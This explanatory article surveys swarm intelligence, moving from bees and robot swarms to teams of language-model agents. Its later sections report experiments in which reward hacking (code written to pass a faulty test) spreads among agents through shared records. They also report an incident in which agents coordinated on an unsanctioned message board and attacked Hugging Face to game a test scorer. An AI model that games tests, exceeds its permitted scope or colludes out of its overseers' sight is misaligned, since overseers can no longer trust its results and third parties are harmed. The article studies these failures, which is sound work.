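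The swarm is equivalent to a learning algorithm, but Soma and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms exist for this kind of choice. In their simulations, swarms decided faster when individuals compared a neighbour's site with their own instead of copying blindly. The bees' rule may have survived because it is so simple for each bee to follow.

### Robot swarms and faulty members

In the best-known experiment with a large robot swarm, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard had 1,024 robots called Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K in 2014. The robots are about three centimetres wide, move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages only with others a few centimetres away. All of them had the same program and a picture of the target shape. Four robots marked the starting point, and the rest worked out their positions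 from their neighbours. Robots at the edge of the group moved around it until they reached a free place inside the shape. Forming a shape took about 12 hours.

At that scale, some robots will almost certainly malfunction. If each has a 1% chance of failing during a task, at least one will fail in about 10% of ten-robot swarms and in nearly every thousand-robot swarm. In the Kilobot experiment, a slow robot could hold up all those behind it, so the program had robots detect and respond to traffic jams.

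A robot that fails completely may do less harm than one that fails partly. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini pointed this out in 2006 for a swarm whose members stay together by keeping in radio contact. A robot that has failed completely is just an obstacle, but one whose motors have failed while its radio still works can hold the whole group in place, because the others keep treating it as a member.

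Robots that spread bad information can do more damage. Suppose 100 robots use the bees' copying rule to choose between sites of quality 0.8 and 0.4, but a few faulty ones always advertise the worse site at a strength of 1. In a well-mixed swarm, each faulty robot keeps on average 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5 working robots at the worse site:

| Faulty robots out of 100 | All robots at the worse site |
|---|---|
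| 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 70 |
| 29 | 100 |

The swarm easily tolerates one faulty robot, but 15 are enough to give the worse site a majority. If the sites are closer in quality, at 0.8 and 0.7, each faulty robot holds ten others to the worse site, and five faulty robots are enough. So a swarm is easiest to mislead when the options are similar, though a mistake then does less harm.

### Why a self-interested agent would follow the rule

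Swarm methods work well even when some members are lost. In the two-path example, starting with five ants instead of ten lowers the expected share on the short path after one round from 65% to 63%. Swarm methods also scale well, because an agent's work depends on its surroundings and not on the size of the group.

These advantages depend on every agent following the rule. Worker bees have little reason to break it, since they rarely reproduce and their genes survive mainly through the colony. Kilobots follow it because one team programmed them all. Language-model versions also depend on this. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes agents that coordinate through a shared document and align "through shared objective functions, not mutual beliefs".

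Agents with separate goals may do better by breaking a swarm method's rules. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to scout a new option, and the information is worth 0.5 points to each of ten agents, including the scout. The group gains a net 4 points, but the scout ends up 0.5 points worse off, so each agent prefers to wait for another to scout. This is a social dilemma, and the ant and bee rules don't solve it. An agent may also leave no trail, to keep a discovery to itself, or leave a false trail to mislead rivals.

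Sometimes an agent serves its own interest by following the rule. An agent that avoids a crowded server to finish its own work faster also reduces the delay for others, and in a potential game such moves lead to an equilibrium. In the migration example, however, agents that left trails in the shared code would each reinforce their own language, and the strongest trail would belong to the busiest agent. Contracts or repeated dealings could give agents a reason to leave honest trails, but the designer would have to add these to the swarm method.

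## Swarms of language-model agents

Developers now call almost any large group of language-model agents a swarm. In the older sense, a swarm has no leader, its members follow simple rules and react only to their surroundings, and adding members takes few resources. A language-model agent is complex and takes a lot of computation to run, because every decision passes through a model with billions of parameters. How the designer connects the agents determines whether they react only to their surroundings and work without a leader.

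In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) measured the resources a language model needed to carry out two classic swarm methods. In a flock of three simulated birds, each bird had a separate prompt for each of the three flocking rules. In an ant colony with a short and a long path, the model used one prompt to choose the path, one to strengthen the trail and one to make it evaporate.

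| 30 trials of each | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking | 3.5 seconds | 1,054 seconds |
| Ant colony | 10 seconds | 1,618 seconds |

The flock needed 1,350 prompts and the ants 1,620, at roughly a second each. The running-time ratios of about 300 for the flock and 160 for the ants understate the difference. Nearly all of the ordinary ant program's ten seconds was fixed overhead, since running it for 500 iterations per trial instead of 18 added only a quarter of a second.

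The ordinary program also kept the flock together better. In the ant test, the language model chose the short path every time in the last phase, compared with 73% for the ordinary program, which reached about 98% by 200 iterations. But the language model's prompt told it when to explore and when to settle on the better path, and an earlier prompt without this schedule led to no exploration. The test also left little for a colony to work out collectively, because there was only one choice of path per iteration and the schedule was fixed in advance.

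Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can coordinate with as little information as a natural swarm has in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, puts agents on a grid, where each sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, remembers five rounds and can send short anonymous messages to nearby agents. The 13 models tested had to surround prey, switch lights in unison, carry food to a nest, form a shape and push an obstacle out of an exit.

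No model did best on every task, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored any points for pushing the obstacle. Each agent weighs 1 and pushes with a force of 2, while the obstacle weighs 5, so at least five agents have to push in the same direction in the same round. In other tasks, agents blocked one another's way, formed groups cut off from the rest, or forgot where the nest was. Larger groups were better at pushing but worse at foraging, probably because of crowding.

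An agent's next move was often easier to predict from messages than from its view of the grid, but the messages' content had little connection with the group's success. The agents reacted to one another without forming a useful plan. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and had not been trained on the tasks, so newer ones may do better.

### Shared files as trails

Stigmergy is easier to apply to language models than flocking is. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) cites Heylighen's four components of stigmergy: an agent, a medium that keeps traces, the trace, and a rule that links the trace to a later action. In a software project, the medium is the code repository, a failing test can be the trace, and a prompt such as "fix the first failing test you find" supplies the rule.

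*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives shared documents, comments and task queues as further examples. Some of these traces are signals, like an ant's pheromone, while others are the work itself, like the wasp's half-built funnel.

*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes agents that start on a schedule and remember nothing between runs except what is on a shared board. Some look for problems and post them, others propose fixes, and reviewers decide which fixes to accept. A manager agent also assigns work through the board. The agents therefore do much of their coordination through the traces they leave on the board, but the system keeps a central check because errors can spread through a team that lacks one.

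Unlike an ant's pheromone trail, which evaporates, a file stays until somebody changes it. Designers who want old traces to lose influence have to program the decay themselves.

### Local quality signals with decay

Rodriguez's agents, which coordinate through a shared document, do have such decay. In the main test, they arranged meetings in rooms. A program scored each part of the schedule for problems such as double bookings, and agents proposed changes where the score was worst. The program applied only changes that improved the score. Over time, the scores of repaired parts worsened again, so that agents would return to them.

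Rodriguez ran 270 trials of each method. The agents with local scores solved 48.5% of the problems. Agents that discussed the schedule solved 11.1%, a hierarchy with a manager solved 1.5%, and agents that worked on the parts in sequence or at random solved 0.4%. The hierarchy is a weak baseline because it solved only four of 270 schedules, so beating it is little evidence about hierarchies in general.

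It is unclear whether decay helps. In a separate test, the agents solved 29 of 30 problems with decay and 26 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method needs a program that can score each part of the work, and it suits problems where repairing one part rarely damages another.

### One learned rule for every agent

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply a swarm's rule instead of writing the rule by hand. Every agent uses the same model and sees only its own information and signals from its neighbours. Each signal shows how new a claim is, how much support and opposition it has, and how long it will last. The agent then chooses an action and a message, and decides whether to change its current commitment.

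Zou and colleagues trained the model to imitate the decisions GPT-4o made from the same limited view. They also trained it to make the same decision when its neighbours' labels changed, and to predict its local situation one round later.

In one benchmark, each agent held part of the data needed for an answer. The table shows how often the group succeeded:

| Agents | Learned rule | Hand-written rule | Plain messages | No messages |
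|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 10.7% |
| 32 | 79.0% | 69.7% | 67.0% | 9.8% |
| 64 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The learned rule had a modest advantage in small groups but a large one in groups of 64 agents, where the best other method reached 43.7%. Without further training, groups of 128 still succeeded about 48% of the time. But on the hardest of three levels, groups of 64 succeeded only 17.1% of the time.

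A fixed program handles part of the coordination by checking messages and deleting expired ones. When Zou and colleagues removed either its handling of conflicting evidence or the agents' ability to reverse a commitment, groups could no longer recover from an early mistake. Removing decay mostly slowed their recovery.

### Coordination that nobody asked for

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate without knowing that others existed. Four agents each received an arithmetic task and access to a shared place to store notes, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace.

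Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, the second had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. The first agent could calculate its own sum, 34, but had no way to calculate the other, 39, so it could reach the answer, 1,326, only by finding the second agent's note.

When two GPT-6 Astra agents used a shared store, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent had a private store with the same description, they never both did. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private ones.

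The result depended heavily on a sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Every agent that needed a partner's number looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. With the sentence, almost all looked again after the partner had written something. Without it, none did, and the number of runs in which any agent read another's note fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment.

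Models also differed in how often they left notes. At least one agent read another's note in all 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only two of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Sonnet and Gemini found and used them in at least 48 of 50 runs. Both models could use notes, but had failed to coordinate because they rarely left any.

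This is coordination only in a weak sense, because the task text named the missing number, and an agent that found an entry with that name didn't have to realise that someone else had written it. Abrahamsson and colleagues don't claim that the agents intended to communicate. When the second researcher worded the prompts and tasks differently, Astra's joint successes fell to 13 of 50. Even so, the experiment shows that a shared store can become a communication channel when neither the prompt nor the designer presents it as one.

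### Coordinated against independent agents

Coordination takes time and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so its benefits have to justify using them. Anthropic compared coordinated agents with independent ones by having agents running Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In the coordinated approach, 45 agents received the same instructions, and each had its own machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. In the independent approach, each agent searched an assigned part of the code.

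The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, about three per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

The coordinating agents may therefore have gained more from choosing where to look than from working together. Independent agents with the same freedom would have been a fairer comparison. Despite their larger search, the coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents also built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

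In this task, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, which required their code to fit together. The agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the main version.

A group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. Agents had often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the work. Groups of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared work.

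Anthropic also tried assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad, even when the agents merged their code smoothly. The controls were confusing and the pace didn't suit human players.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents also pick up bad methods from a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade.

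In most of the team experiments, agents could see their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so the check rejected correct code and accepted cheats.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of these agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they could see any teammate's work.

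The team instructions included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and this sentence largely explains the difference. Lone agents given it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

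| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the experiment. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) placed agents that had learned to cheat in training alongside agents that hadn't. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

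### Rejected cheats and warnings

Cheating spread even when it was caught. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

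Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often with that label. A visible cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, even when the cheat is labelled "rejected". If the second explanation matters, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help more than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

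Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem whose record was empty. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect didn't carry over.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 each saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

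The planted agent can't have caused all of this directly. Eleven per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted agent's code in the first round. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing teammates fail is a second cause. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat that spreads on one problem may not spread on another.

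Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. With warnings, cheating in the networks was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In small teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But in another experiment with a single warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted.

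All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which no one planted the first cheat. The agents were trying to prove mathematical statements, and the platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

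### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and some of them attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving their tasks as instructed.

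The agents started without leaders, but leadership soon emerged. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

To get results that would help the rest, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Self-interested agents would normally leave such work to others, as in the scouting dilemma. Some of these agents volunteered, while others gave in to pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

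Although the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. At least one refused, according to an excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

### What remains uncertain about the cause

The test probably contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the board.

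Influence from other agents is harder to measure. The high rate of joining looks like the contagion in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat. Anderson points out that agents at OpenAI probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them a justification for something they were already inclined to do.

Training may also have played a part, and OpenAI believes it did. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI has said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

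The outside investigation could not settle this because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as theirs.

The volume of evidence was another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Some of the agents on the board had run on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

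Rerunning the agents with solvable tasks, or without access to the board, could help tell these causes apart. But the investigators had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either.
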